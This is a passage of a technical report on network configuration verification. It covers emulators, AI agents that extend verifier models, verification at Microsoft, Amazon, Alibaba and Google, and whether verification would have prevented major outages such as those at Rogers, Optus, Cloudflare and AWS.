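An emulator runs the maker's own router software in virtual machines or containers, so it reproduces undocumented behaviour without anyone having to describe it. Microsoft researchers presented CrystalNet, an emulator for large cloud networks, in 2017. Emulation needs a lot of computing power, and Ye and colleagues put the cost at $100 an hour for a single data centre.

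CrystalNet saves resources by emulating only the part of the network inside a "safe boundary", beyond which a change should have no effect. Gao and colleagues estimate that this method could miss about 60% of the incidents at ByteDance, partly because it assumes operators rarely remove or rewrite the list of networks in a route's path, which ByteDance's engineers often do.

ByteDance's emulator, Crescent, always includes all the core devices, which connect data centres to each other and to outside networks. More than 90% of the incidents caused by network changes had started on these devices. Crescent includes only a sample of the switches inside data centres, because their configurations are highly standardised. In total, it emulates thousands of devices, which is less than 2% of ByteDance's devices. The sample might miss a data-centre switch that departs from the standard configuration.

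Another ByteDance incident shows the kind of error an emulator can catch. An engineer moved traffic away from a router by disabling a group of BGP neighbours, then enabled the group again. On this vendor's routers, disabling a group also deletes the lines that assign neighbours to it, and enabling the group doesn't restore them. The group's policy had made all the paths equally long. Without that policy, one path appeared shorter than the rest, and so much traffic moved to it that its link became severely congested. A verifier that read only the configuration the engineer expected would have missed the error, because the disable command had changed the actual configuration.

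Krentsel and colleagues built a prototype at Google that combines emulation with verification. It loads the configurations into emulated routers, waits for the routes to settle and copies the forwarding tables into Batfish. Batfish then checks the tables for all packets without using its own model of routing.

In one test with three routers in a row, the prototype found that all of them could reach each other, while ordinary Batfish reported that the middle router couldn't reach one of its neighbours. The results differed because Batfish ignored an interface's address when it appeared before the line that allowed the interface to have one. The real router software accepted the two lines in either order.

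An emulated copy of a 30-router section of Google's network, with millions of routes from each BGP neighbour, took 12 to 17 minutes to start and about three minutes to settle. The researchers also ran 1,000 emulated routers on a cluster of 17 machines. The operators they surveyed most often cited missing support for protocols and features as the reason for not using verifiers, and emulation largely removes this problem.

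### What emulation cannot cover

Each emulation run covers only one environment, so the operator loses guarantees that hold for every combination of failures and outside announcements. Testing each link failure on its own may be practical, but at three minutes per run, one emulated copy of a network with 1,000 links would need almost three years to test every pair of link failures. A model-based tool such as YU can check all the pairs together.

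Outside announcements are even harder to cover. B's neighbour could announce any of more than 8 billion address ranges, alone or in combination. As with Batfish's simulations, an engineer would find the diamond's fault only by thinking to try a harmful announcement.

If a network has several stable states, one run of an emulation shows only one of them. Krentsel and colleagues suggest running several copies in parallel, although this doesn't guarantee that every state will appear. Emulated routers also lack the real forwarding chips. At Google, a hardware fault once prevented a router from storing some of its forwarding entries, and neither an emulator nor a model would have predicted it.

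### Letting AI extend the model

Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever argue in *Self-evolving network verifiers* (August 2026) that verifiers should keep their models but people should stop writing them by hand. In their system, an AI coding agent extends the model, and a trusted source, which can be an emulator or another verifier, supplies the correct routes for one configuration and environment at a time.

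Comparing the two takes some care, because the model is a formula covering many environments and the source gives one set of routes. As before, let N be the formula for the network's stable states and e the environment. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the correct routes, and m₁, m₂ and so on the matching variables in the formula. An SMT solver then answers two queries:

```
N ∧ e ∧ (m₁ = r₁ AND m₂ = r₂ AND ...)    should have a solution
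N ∧ e ∧ (m₁ ≠ r₁ OR  m₂ ≠ r₂ OR  ...)    should have no solution
```

The query with equals signs checks that the model allows the real state. If the model excludes that state, the verifier could approve a network that has a fault in it. The query with unequal signs checks that the model allows no other state, since extra states can cause false alarms. Both queries assume that the network has only one stable state in each environment.

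In the diamond with all links up and no outside announcement, A's correct OSPF cost is 20. If a mistake in N forced the cost to be 30, the query with equals signs would have no solution. If N did not constrain the cost, that query would have a solution, but the other query would return a wrong value such as 40.

Any failed query goes to the coding agent as a counterexample. The agent edits the model, and the system reruns all the tests to check that the edit hasn't broken anything else. Once they all pass, another agent reads the code and tries to write new tests that the model will fail. The process ends when every test passes and this agent has no more tests to propose.

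Protogeros and colleagues started with a verifier of about 3,000 lines and had coding agents add three features. OSPF areas divide a large network into parts with separate maps. BGP route reflection lets a few routers pass routes on to the rest, so they don't all need sessions with each other. L3VPN over EVPN keeps customers' routes separate on a shared network. Each run used either Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent.

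| Feature | Source of correct routes | Cost with Opus | Cost with Sonnet | Final tests, all passed (Opus, Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSPF areas | Batfish | $41.80 | $35.80 | 544, 648 |
| Route reflection | Batfish | $30.10 | $18.70 | 600, 600 |
| L3VPN over EVPN | Emulated routers | $37.20 | $25.00 | 596, 582 |

A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not succeed at any of the three.

For route reflection, the agents at first followed the published standard. Under that standard, a router choosing between two otherwise equal routes compares the identifiers of the routers that first brought them into the network, and then the number of reflector groups each route has passed through. FRRouting, an open-source router program, makes these comparisons in the opposite order. The agents switched to FRRouting's order after the tests showed that the standard's order gave the wrong routes.

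However, the agents learned this from Batfish's model of FRRouting, not from FRRouting itself. A verifier trained to agree with Batfish will also copy its mistakes, such as those Metha found. The evidence from L3VPN is stronger because the correct routes came from emulated routers running FRRouting. There, the agents discovered that a router prefers its own routes because of a setting that the standards don't mention and that the router never sends to others.

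### Why passing the tests is not a proof

The tests show only that the model is correct for the configurations and environments they cover. In five of the six runs, the model passed all the existing tests and then failed some of the new ones. The model may still get some cases wrong when the agent that writes tests can't come up with any more. Each test also covers only one environment, but operators will rely on the model for all environments.

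Protogeros and colleagues reply that hand-written models don't come with proofs either, and that developers check them with similar tests. The comparison is fair, although a developer who wrote a model may know better which cases it leaves out. The researchers suggest measuring test coverage by deliberately changing parts of the model. If changing a part doesn't alter any test result, the tests never exercised that part.

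Correct models can also differ greatly in speed. On a network of 18 routers, Opus's model of OSPF areas did not finish checking all single-link failures in 20 minutes, while Sonnet's took 0.16 seconds. After the researchers told Opus that its model also had to work on larger networks, Opus reduced the time to 0.4 seconds, and the model still passed every test. For L3VPN, Opus's model was faster than Sonnet's.

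### TypoNet

TypoNet, from July 2026, uses AI to write a model of a network from the network's records. In *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them*, Hè and Apostolaki (2026) limit the language model to translating these records into logical rules, which a solver uses to answer questions. A second agent, the Detractor, tries to refute each rule with evidence such as a measurement of which devices can reach each other. If it succeeds, the language model has to repair the rule.

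On an emulated network of 515 devices, this produced 128 rules, of which people wrote seven. The Detractor raised 214 counterexamples, and the process took three hours and cost $18.60. The rules agreed with the network on 97.4% of behaviour that TypoNet had not seen while building them. Without the Detractor, agreement was 41%, because many rules looked plausible but never applied to any real state. Hè and Apostolaki also planted 50 wrong rules, and the Detractor caught 48.

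The rules describe how networks behave in general, so they can apply to other networks. When the researchers moved them to an emulated network of 1,191 devices, 118 of the 128 rules needed no changes. Once the rules existed, the solver answered four sample questions in 5 to 34 milliseconds each, without using the language model.

An agreement of 97.4% means about one disagreement in 38 cases, which is too many if an operator plans to treat each answer as a proof. Even if the solver works perfectly, a wrong rule can lead to a wrong answer. The tests also used an emulated network, so the figure doesn't show how well TypoNet would match real equipment. Hè and Apostolaki warn that a production network can change so quickly that a model becomes outdated within hours and may then certify a property that no longer holds. TypoNet can't yet model devices with memory, such as many firewalls.

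### Proving the router software

Engineers could try to prove from the router software's code that a model matches it, instead of testing the match. Such proofs used to take far too much work for most programs. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs in the code.

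Similar proofs for router software could rule out some crashes, such as those caused by memory errors. Proving that a router chooses routes exactly as a verifier's model predicts would be harder, because it would require a precise specification of the whole route selection process. FRRouting's code is public, so researchers could attempt both kinds of proof now. For most commercial routers, the makers would have to write the proofs themselves or share their code.

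## How large operators use network verification

Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba each built their own network verifiers and run them every day. Google spent several years trying, without success, to use Batfish on its global network. Outside the largest cloud companies, few engineers seem to use verification.

### Microsoft

Microsoft has used a tool called SecGuru to check access control lists in its Azure cloud since 2013, according to *Validating datacenters at scale* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2019). SecGuru compares each list with a set of short specifications called contracts. One contract, for example, forbids customers' machines from reaching the remote login ports of management devices. SecGuru turns the list into a formula over the bits of a packet header, and the SMT solver Z3 searches for a packet that the list permits and the contract forbids. If a contract requires access,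 Z3 searches for a packet that the list wrongly blocks.

The contracts rarely change, but the addresses they cover often do. Bjørner and Jayaraman report in *Checking Cloud Contracts in Microsoft Azure* more than 40,000 checks a month, each taking 150 to 600 milliseconds. While new data centres were being built, SecGuru raised about one alert a day, typically covering some 16,000 addresses. Engineers also used it to shorten an old company-wide list from about 3,000 rules to 1,000 without causing an outage. The alerts show that mistakes were common, though many might never have caused an outage.

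A second tool, RCDC (Reality Checker for Data Centers), checks forwarding tables. Azure's data centres have a regular, layered design, so software can work out from a switch's position what its table should contain. Each rack of servers connects to a switch called a leaf. Switches called cluster spines join the leaves of one cluster, and data centre spines join the clusters. For packets going from cluster X to a rack in cluster Y, the contracts would look roughly like this:

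| Switch | Required next hop | Hops left |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf in X | A spine of X | 4 |
| Spine of X | A data centre spine | 3 |
| Data centre spine | A spine of Y | 2 |
| Spine of Y | The leaf for that rack | 1 |

RCDC checks each switch's table only against that switch's own contract. If every switch passes, each hop brings the packet one step closer to its rack, so the packet can't loop and reaches the rack's leaf after four hops. Engineers make this argument only once for the whole design. Timepiece uses similar reasoning, but its users have to write an interface for each router, whereas Microsoft derives the contracts automatically from its network architecture. RCDC also doesn't need a consistent snapshot of the whole network, because each check uses a single table.

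Another contract requires switches in the same layer of a cluster to treat the cluster's addresses identically. Checking it can reveal faults that users haven't noticed yet. If all but one of a group of redundant switches are misconfigured, traffic may still flow normally until the correctly configured one fails.

The guarantee depends on Microsoft having correct records of the network, since a cable in the wrong port could break the chain of hops even if every table matched its contract. It also depends on the network's regular design, so the method would not transfer easily to a network with many exceptions.

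According to *The only constant in life is change* (Tantsura, 2022), Microsoft was continuously checking the tables of more than 100,000 devices by 2022. RCDC runs over 5 billion Z3 queries a day, according to Microsoft Research's project page, last updated in April 2025. For 100,000 devices, that would be about 50,000 small queries per device a day. Microsoft says the faults these checks find include configuration errors, software bugs, faulty hardware and mistakes made while troubleshooting.

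Azure's engineers make thousands of changes a day, and RCDC's checks of live tables would find a bad change only after it took effect. Microsoft therefore also predicts the tables in advance, and Tantsura describes two ways it does this. A simulator covers an entire Azure region of up to 10,000 routers within minutes, and engineers compare its results with the live network every day. An emulator takes about an hour and covers only part of a data centre. It uses more than 30 million processor-core hours a year, equivalent to about 3,400 cores running continuously. A verifier then checks the predicted tables against tests that engineers have written, which must hold for all packets.

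### Amazon

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) build virtual networks out of subnets, route tables, firewalls and other parts that AWS implements in software. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, by Backes, Bayless and colleagues, presents Tiros, a tool that checks these networks. Tiros combines a formal description of how each kind of part behaves, a snapshot of one customer's network and a question about that network into a formula, which it passes to a solver.

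One version of Tiros uses Datalog, with more than 240 rules for AWS's networking. Two of the rules define when someone can tunnel from one machine to another using SSH, a protocol for remote login:

```
canSshTunnel(a, b)  if  canSsh(a, b)
canSshTunnel(a, b)  if  canSshTunnel(a, c) AND canSshTunnel(c, b)
```

The second rule covers chains of any length, so Tiros can find an indirect route to a database through several other machines.

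Another version uses an SMT solver called MonoSAT, which can reason about paths in a graph. The graph's nodes are the parts of the network, and a packet's header determines which edges it can cross. For example, only packets with the source address 10.0.0.5 can cross the edge from a network interface with that address to its subnet. To check whether anyone on the internet can log in to a machine, the solver looks for a header with destination port 22 and a path that a packet with that header could take.

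On 10,000 snapshots of customers' networks from December 2018, the median time was 1.4 seconds with MonoSAT and 5.1 seconds with Datalog. MonoSAT could also handle 100,000 machines in most tests on artificial networks, which Datalog never could. But on one network of 10,000 machines, MonoSAT took almost an hour and Datalog took 81 seconds, because MonoSAT needed a separate run for each of a vast number of paths. A third version, for a general theorem prover, was too slow to be useful.

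AWS built Tiros into Amazon Inspector, a security service, and also uses it to produce some of the evidence for audits under the payment card industry's security standard. Before deploying a new network design, the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates uses a system based on Tiros to prove that the design has no path through which an attacker could extract data.

AWS offers two tools for analyzing network access. According to AWS's guide *Reachability Analyzer* (2026), Reachability Analyzer checks whether traffic can get from one chosen point to another. It returns the shortest path or identifies a component that blocks the traffic, such as a firewall rule or a route table. Network Access Analyzer reports the paths that match a customer's description of a kind of access, according to AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026). For example, a customer could look for any path from the internet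 to a database without naming each pair of machines. Both tools have been available in AWS's regions for US government customers since October 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon VPC Reachability Analyzer and Amazon VPC Network Access Analyzer* (2025).

AWS has a big advantage in keeping its model accurate because it wrote the software that the model describes. Someone modelling a commercial router may have to run experiments to discover an undocumented default, but AWS's engineers can check their own code and update the model when a product changes.

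Reachability Analyzer ignores IPv6 addresses and doesn't support some kinds of firewall rule. It also sends no packets and doesn't check whether the servers behind a load balancer are working, so a destination it reports as reachable may not respond.

### Alibaba

Hoyan checks planned changes to Alibaba's wide-area network, which is less regular than an Azure data centre and has routers from several makers. The network grew from a few hundred routers in 2017 to more than 2,000 in 2024. Over the same period, the number of address prefixes Hoyan has to cover rose from tens of thousands to millions, and engineers began to expect answers in minutes instead of hours.

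Simulating all the routes on one server took more than half an hour, so Yuan and colleagues divided them between ten servers, which reduced the time to 6.6 minutes. Calculating the paths of billions of traffic flows takes another 3.6 minutes. Hoyan sorts both routes and flows by address before dividing them, so a server handling traffic for one range of addresses doesn't have to load the routes for all the others. When the route simulation also includes the core routers of the data centres, it covers around 10,000 routers and takes 25 minutes.

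Each week, engineers manually submit tens of requests to Hoyan for high-risk changes, and automated systems submit hundreds for low-risk ones. Hoyan finds tens of risky changes a year. The paper's abstract describes these as prevented incidents, but the body says only that some of them could have led to severe incidents.

Incorrect commands caused 37.5% of the risks found in 2024, flawed change plans 34.4%, and existing misconfigurations 15.6%. These percentages would fit a total of 32 risks. Existing misconfigurations are especially hard for people to find because the planned change is correct and the old mistake has had no effect so far. In one case, engineers had prepared two routers to move traffic to a new part of the network, but the policy on one router lacked the rule that would accept the new route. Hoyan predicted that, after the change, this router would send its traffic the wrong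 way and overload a link.

In another case, checking only the intended effect would have missed a mistake. An engineer wanted to move traffic for certain IPv6 addresses to a different internet provider. Hoyan confirmed that this traffic would move, but also predicted that a link would be overloaded. The engineer had used an IPv4 command, which on that vendor's routers would have moved all the other IPv6 traffic too.

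Hoyan approved at least one bad change. The engineer had correctly specified what should change but forgot to require that everything else stay the same. The change altered other routes, and engineers had to undo it. Hoyan can now add the missing requirement by default.

### What explains Alibaba's fall in misconfiguration incidents?

Yuan and colleagues say that Hoyan helped reduce the share of network incidents caused by misconfiguration from 56% to 5%. The remaining 5% involve errors outside Hoyan's scope, such as an incorrect maximum packet size.

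An increase in other incidents can't plausibly explain why the share caused by misconfiguration fell from 56% to 5%. Suppose there were originally 100 incidents a year, 56 of them caused by misconfiguration. If the other 44 stayed constant, a 5% share would mean about two misconfiguration incidents a year. If the others doubled to 88, it would mean about five, still a fall of more than 90%. For misconfiguration incidents to stay at 56 a year, the others would have to become 24 times as common.

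Hoyan's contribution to the fall is harder to determine. The 56% comes from a 2018 workshop paper about automating configuration management, and automation can prevent typing errors without verification. Alibaba has also been rebuilding its wide-area network since 2023. The newer design may be easier to configure correctly, although moving traffic onto it was one of the riskiest kinds of change. The two figures may also cover different networks, or engineers may have classified the causes differently.

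The risks that Hoyan caught are more direct evidence that it helped than the fall in incidents is. Comparing the two would require the number of incidents, which Alibaba hasn't published. Hoyan probably caused much of the fall, but the before-and-after figures alone aren't enough to show this.

*Model-Based Diagnosis* (2025) includes a similar report from an unnamed global cloud provider. The provider says verification has greatly reduced its configuration errors, and that faults in switch hardware or software now account for 66% of its network failures.

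### Google

*Libra*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, describes a verifier that Google's researchers built more than a decade ago to find faults in forwarding tables quickly. Engineers at one large data centre had recorded 57 such faults in 14 months: 35 missing entries, 11 loops and 11 cases where traffic disappeared. One fault cut off traffic to hundreds of servers and took several days to trace.

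Libra first avoids snapshots that combine tables from different moments. It receives a timestamped message for each routing change, but the timestamps may be wrong by up to ε. If no messages arrive for 2ε, no change can still be outstanding, so the reconstructed tables describe a state that really existed. With ε at 100 milliseconds, the tables of a data centre with a few thousand switches were stable in this sense for 99.9% of a day.

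The tool then divides the forwarding entries by destination prefix and checks each prefix separately for loops and dead ends. In an emulated data centre with 10,000 switches, this took about a minute on 50 servers.

Configurations were much harder to verify. From 2017 to 2021, Google's engineers tried and failed to use Batfish on a global network with routers from several makers. Krentsel and colleagues attribute the failure to missing features, modelling errors and the work of keeping up with changes in router software. For example, Batfish does not support RSVP-TE, a protocol that reserves capacity along a path. Missing features were still a problem in 2025, when Batfish could not parse any of the 1,500 production configurations. Batfish does work on other real networks, so these trials are mainly evidence that it is a poor fit for Google's network.

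Google uses formal methods for tasks such as testing switches with SwitchV. But checking configurations would not prevent every outage. Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2026) report in *CrossCheck* that incorrect inputs to the network's central controller are a leading cause of major outages at a large operator. Their system checks those inputs and ran alongside a live network for four weeks.

### Adoption by other operators

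Some companies now sell verifiers to other operators. *Scaling Data Plane Verification with Intent-based Slicing* (2024) lists several commercial products and notes that the early deployments were designed for the largest cloud providers. The availability of these products doesn't show how many engineers use them.

Krentsel and colleagues surveyed 30 network engineers in 2025. Two thirds had heard of network verification, but only 30% had tried it. Among those who knew the tools, 74% named missing protocols or features as one of the biggest barriers, and 52% named poor integration with their existing tools. The researchers also interviewed ten other engineers. Two had tried to use Batfish in production, but none of the ten was using it at the time.

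Even a random sample of 30 engineers would leave a plausible range of 17% to 48% for the share who had tried verification. The researchers instead recruited people through online forums for network operators and through other participants. Forum members may be more interested in new tools than most engineers, in which case the survey would overstate adoption. But only four of the 30 worked for cloud providers, so the survey provides little evidence about the companies where verification is most common.

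Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba each built a verifier for their own network, so each verifier had to support only the features that company used. Microsoft could also derive specifications from its network's regular design, and Amazon had written the software it was modelling. Size alone does not distinguish the companies that use verification from those that don't, since Google's network is among the largest.

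Alibaba had neither advantage to the same degree and had to do far more work to keep its model accurate. According to its 2025 paper, about 54% of the accuracy problems found in Hoyan from September 2022 to March 2023 came from errors in the company's own monitoring data, such as missing routes or an outdated map of the network. Only about 6% came from differences between router makers, although the team had already corrected many of those. An operator with poor records of its network would therefore get unreliable results even with a perfect model of every router.

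All three companies also build the checks into their normal work. Alibaba's automated systems send changes directly to Hoyan, and Microsoft checks live tables continuously, so engineers don't have to remember to run a separate tool. A company that makes thousands of changes a day can justify the cost of this integration more easily than one with 50 routers and a few changes a week.

There is much less evidence from telecommunications carriers. Seven of the engineers in the survey worked for internet service providers, and some of the ten interviewees worked for commercial providers, but Krentsel and colleagues don't report separate survey results for them. Carriers that run equipment from several makers and rely on protocols such as RSVP-TE would face many of the problems that Google had with Batfish. Their networks are large enough to benefit from verification, but they would probably need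 either a team like Alibaba's or a commercial verifier that already supports their equipment.

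## Major outages and whether verification would have prevented them

Existing verification methods would probably have prevented two of the seven large outages below. The other five involved router limits, maintenance commands or automation software that most network verifiers don't model.

Whether verification would have prevented an outage depends on which property the network violated, what model would have shown the violation, whether the necessary information existed before the change, and whether an existing tool could have run the check. Answering these questions involves some guesswork because operators rarely publish the configurations that failed.

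### Errors in routing policy

On 8 July 2022, during the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade, staff at the Canadian carrier Rogers deleted a filter from the routers that connect its core network to its customers. The routers' standard configuration passed internet routes from BGP into OSPF, and the filter had blocked most of them. Without it, the routers sent the full internet routing table to the core routers, which ran out of memory and processing power and began to fail within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not call emergency services. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability Following the 8 July* (2024), a review for Canada's telecommunications regulator, restoring service took about 26 hours.

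A reachability check might well have passed this change. Suppose that in the diamond network, B receives the full internet table from its outside neighbour, but a filter allows only one of those routes into OSPF. If an engineer deletes the filter, A, C and D each receive hundreds of thousands of extra routes. In the model, packets still reach the servers because router memory is unlimited.

The change broke the rule that only selected routes may enter OSPF. Rogers wanted to change how its routers distributed the addresses of certain name servers, so the specification could have required all other OSPF routes to stay the same. Simulators such as Batfish compute the routes that pass from one protocol to another, and comparing their results before and after the change would have revealed the flood of routes into OSPF, as long as the simulation included a realistic set of outside routes. The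 configurations contained everything else the check needed, so verification would probably have prevented this outage.

Verification could have prevented the Rogers outage only if the company had run the check. Rogers initially rated the upgrade as high risk, but its scoring algorithm lowered the sixth phase to low risk because of earlier successes. Staff therefore didn't have to test the change in a laboratory or get approval from more senior managers. If Rogers had verified only high-risk changes, it would not have checked this one.

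Cloudflare's outage in July 2025 also came from an error in deciding which routes to announce. The company runs a public DNS resolver at 1.1.1.1, which looks up the addresses for names such as www.example.com. Cloudflare's data centres worldwide all announce the resolver's prefixes through BGP. Cloudflare (2025) reports that on 6 June, engineers preparing a new service accidentally attached the resolver's prefixes to it. The service was not yet in use, so no routes changed and no alert fired.

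On 14 July, engineers added an offline test location to the new service. Several engineers had reviewed the change, but Cloudflare's systems then assigned the resolver's prefixes to that location alone, and data centres everywhere withdrew their routes. The resolver was unavailable to most of its users worldwide for 62 minutes.

Verification could likely have prevented this outage too. Checking the change would have required little more than a table of prefixes, services and locations, which Cloudflare had. A specification that allowed only the new service's routes to change would have caught the error in July. It would have missed the error in June, when no routes changed, but a rule against attaching one prefix to two services could have caught it then. A general-purpose verifier could not read Cloudflare's internal format, but it could check the announcements generated from it.

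### Limits that disconnect routers

Rogers' core routers had no limit on how much routing data they would accept, and Xona Partners concluded that such a limit could have prevented the failure. Sixteen months later, similar limits shut down the network of the Australian carrier Optus.

On 8 November 2023, Singtel, the parent company of Optus, upgraded software at an internet exchange in North America. During the upgrade, Optus received its outside routes over an alternate link that "happened to be configured differently", as its chief executive told a Senate inquiry. The resulting extra routes spread through the network and exceeded a preset limit on about 90 routers, each of which disconnected itself from the core. iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings* reports that the limits were defaults set by the manufacturer, Cisco.

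The outage lasted about 12 hours and affected an estimated 10.2 million subscribers and 400,000 small businesses, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*. At least 2,697 emergency calls failed, although Optus had first put the number at 229.

No set of outside announcements should have been able to disconnect all the edge routers. To check this property, a model has to count the routes each router receives and include what the router does when it reaches its route limit. Minesweeper's formula can't do this because it describes only the routes that matter for one packet. A simulator could count routes. Engineers would have to supply the announcements from the alternate link and add the limit to the model, but the Optus team didn't know the limit existed.

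It is unclear whether Optus could have learned in advance which routes would arrive over the alternate link, but a verifier that treated the announcements as unknown would not have required this information. It would have shown that any neighbour able to send enough routes could disconnect every edge router, unless a filter at the border capped the number. Verification could therefore have prevented the Optus outage, but only with a richer model.

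### Commands with unexpected effects

The Microsoft outage of 25 January 2023 began when an engineer adding capacity to the company's wide-area network in Madrid ran a command to clear the database of the protocol that computes routes inside the network. Network Computing's *A Deep Dive into the Recent Microsoft Cloud Outage* quotes Microsoft's explanation that this command affects only the local router on equipment from two manufacturers, but on equipment from a third it makes every router running the protocol recompute its map of the network. BGP routers then had to readvertise their routes, and connections to all prefixes took about 1 hour and 40 minutes to return.

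Network Computing says millions of users had trouble reaching Microsoft's services. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, says the worst part of the outage lasted about 90 minutes. Microsoft's preliminary review, reproduced in QContact's *Azure Issue in South Africa*, puts the whole outage at just over five and a half hours, although most regions had recovered within two hours.

A verifier that compares stable states would probably have found no problem, since the routers eventually settled on working routes. The command violated the requirement that traffic keep flowing during the change. Predicting the failure would have required a model of what the command does on each manufacturer's routers, and of what happens to packets while the routers recompute their routes.

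An emulator could have shown this if it included several routers and the third manufacturer's software. Microsoft already had such an emulator, and its procedure required tests in both the emulator and a laboratory. But someone had changed the procedure, and the engineers did not repeat the tests. Better enforcement of the procedure might have been enough to prevent the outage.

Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 also began with a maintenance command, which was meant to assess the spare capacity of the backbone joining the company's data centres but disconnected the entire backbone. Facebook (2021) explains that its DNS servers withdraw their BGP routes if they can't reach a data centre, because this usually means their own connection is faulty. With the backbone down, they all withdrew their routes, and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook. The outage lasted six hours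 and also took down Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, according to 9to5Mac's *Facebook offers more details on Monday outage*.

Any verifier could show that removing every link disconnects the data centres. Predicting that a command for measuring capacity would remove them would have been harder. It would have required a model of Facebook's maintenance software, which a tool that reads only router configurations would probably not have. Facebook hasn't identified the command, so it is unclear how easily anyone could have predicted its effect.

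The second stage was more predictable. If engineers had simulated the loss of the backbone and applied the rule for withdrawing routes, they would have seen every DNS site become unreachable. Checking every combination of up to three link failures would not have revealed this.

In both the Facebook and Optus outages, devices followed rules that were sensible for a fault in one place. If one DNS site loses its connection, withdrawing its routes sends users to a working site. If one router is overloaded, disconnecting it may protect the others. The network fails when every site or router does this at once, so checking each device separately can miss the problem.

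### Races and overload in automation

Amazon's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in the software that updates DNS for DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on. Customers' programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*, a program called the Planner regularly produces plans for which addresses DNS should return, and three copies of a second program, the Enactor, install them.

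Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, published an automatic transcript of a talk by Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team. With the invented plan numbers from Howard's talk, the failure went as follows:

1. One Enactor checks that plan 110 is newer than the plan in use, which it is.
2. The Enactor repeatedly fails to obtain a lock, so it has to wait. Meanwhile, the others install newer plans, up to plan 145.
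3. The delayed Enactor finally obtains the lock and installs plan 110 without checking again.
4. The Enactor that installed plan 145 deletes all plans that are much older, including plan 110.

DynamoDB's name now pointed to a deleted plan, so DNS returned no addresses. The Enactors could not repair the fault because each update also had to save the plan in use for a possible rollback, and that plan no longer existed.

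Customers could not open new connections to DynamoDB in the region for almost three hours. The whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours because other systems had fallen behind. For example, the software that manages Amazon's servers had to renew its connections to a large number of them, and many attempts expired before it could finish. AWS doesn't say how many customers were affected.

This kind of fault is called a race, because the result depends on which program acts first. A simplified model has four steps: one Enactor's check and installation, and another's installation and clean-up. If each Enactor performs its own steps in order, there are six possible sequences, and only one matches what happened. A model checker would try all six, whereas a test, Howard said, might run a million times without producing the one that caused the failure.

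Router verifiers don't examine this kind of software, and Amazon had no formal model of it. After the outage, its engineers wrote one in TLA+, a language for describing systems with several programs running at once, and used it to validate their fix. Outsiders also modelled the race condition. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) builds on an earlier model by Waqas Younas, which ChatGPT translated into TLA+.

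Amazon's model showed that the original design was correct. Later code changes introduced the race, so proving the design correct at the start would not have prevented the outage. Amazon's AI assistant, Amazon Q, compared the model with the production code and found the differences that caused the race, along with some harmless simplifications. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) suggests that AI could make it much easier to keep models consistent with code. Network verification would not have prevented the outage, but a model checker might have if engineers had kept its model up to date.

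A more recent failure at Microsoft combined an overload with a misleading health check. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes how a temporary hold on updates to Azure's network gateways expired on 30 September 2026, and many updates resumed at once. The restarting gateways requested their configurations from regional management services, which an earlier change had slowed and which could not keep up.

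Some of the gateways connect customers' own sites to Azure, each with a backup. The update system marked a restarted gateway as healthy before it had recovered its routes, then restarted the backup. With neither gateway working, customers lost their connections. After about half an hour of failed requests, the gateways fell back on saved configurations. The incident lasted five hours and 45 minutes and affected at least 33 regions. Microsoft doesn't say how many customers were affected.

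Verifying a small model of the update process could show whether at least one gateway in each pair always has its routes. But the model would have to distinguish a gateway marked healthy from one ready to carry traffic. Otherwise, verification would wrongly show that the faulty process is safe. The overload is harder to predict because it depends on request rates and processing times, which aren't in the configurations. A load test would be a better way to look for it.

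### Verdicts

| Outage | Property violated | Model needed | Information available beforehand? | Covered by existing tools? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | Data centres stay connected | Effects of maintenance commands | Unclear | Probably not | Prevented only with a richer model |
| Rogers, 2022 | Only selected routes enter OSPF | Ordinary routing simulation | Yes | Yes | Likely prevented |
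| Microsoft, 2023 | Traffic keeps flowing during a change | Emulation with each manufacturer's software | Yes, through testing | By emulators | Prevented only with a richer model |
| Optus, 2023 | Outside routes can't disconnect every edge router | Route counts and default limits | Partly | No, without additions | Prevented only with a richer model |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Live data centres announce the resolver's prefixes | Prefixes, services and locations | Yes | Yes, using the generated announcements | Likely prevented |
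| Amazon, 2025 | The plan in use is never deleted | Automation code, with every order of steps | Yes, in the code | Not by network verifiers | Not prevented |
| Azure gateways, 2026 | One gateway in each pair has its routes | The update process and its health checks | Partly | No | Lost connections: prevented only with a richer model. Overload: not prevented |

These seven outages can't show what share of all outages verification could prevent, because they are unusually large and operators rarely publish reports about changes that a verifier blocked. The share also depends on the operator. Misconfiguration once caused more than half of Alibaba's network incidents, while faulty switches cause most failures at the unnamed cloud provider that already verifies its configurations.

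### When the checker fails

Facebook already had a tool that was supposed to stop dangerous commands, but a bug prevented it from stopping this one. Facebook hasn't said whether the tool misjudged the command or recognised the danger but failed to block it. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, the company declined to add anything to its published account.

A proof that a verification algorithm is sound can help prevent wrong verdicts, but it doesn't help if the deployment system deploys a configuration that the verifier correctly rejected. Microsoft had a similar problem in October 2025, when a software defect let a faulty Azure configuration bypass safety checks, according to a company statement quoted by The Stack.

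An operator could reduce this risk by making the deployment system refuse any change without a valid approval. The operator could also periodically submit harmful changes to a test copy of the system to confirm that the checks still block them. The same precautions would apply if an AI system wrote the changes.

### Losing the network needed for repair

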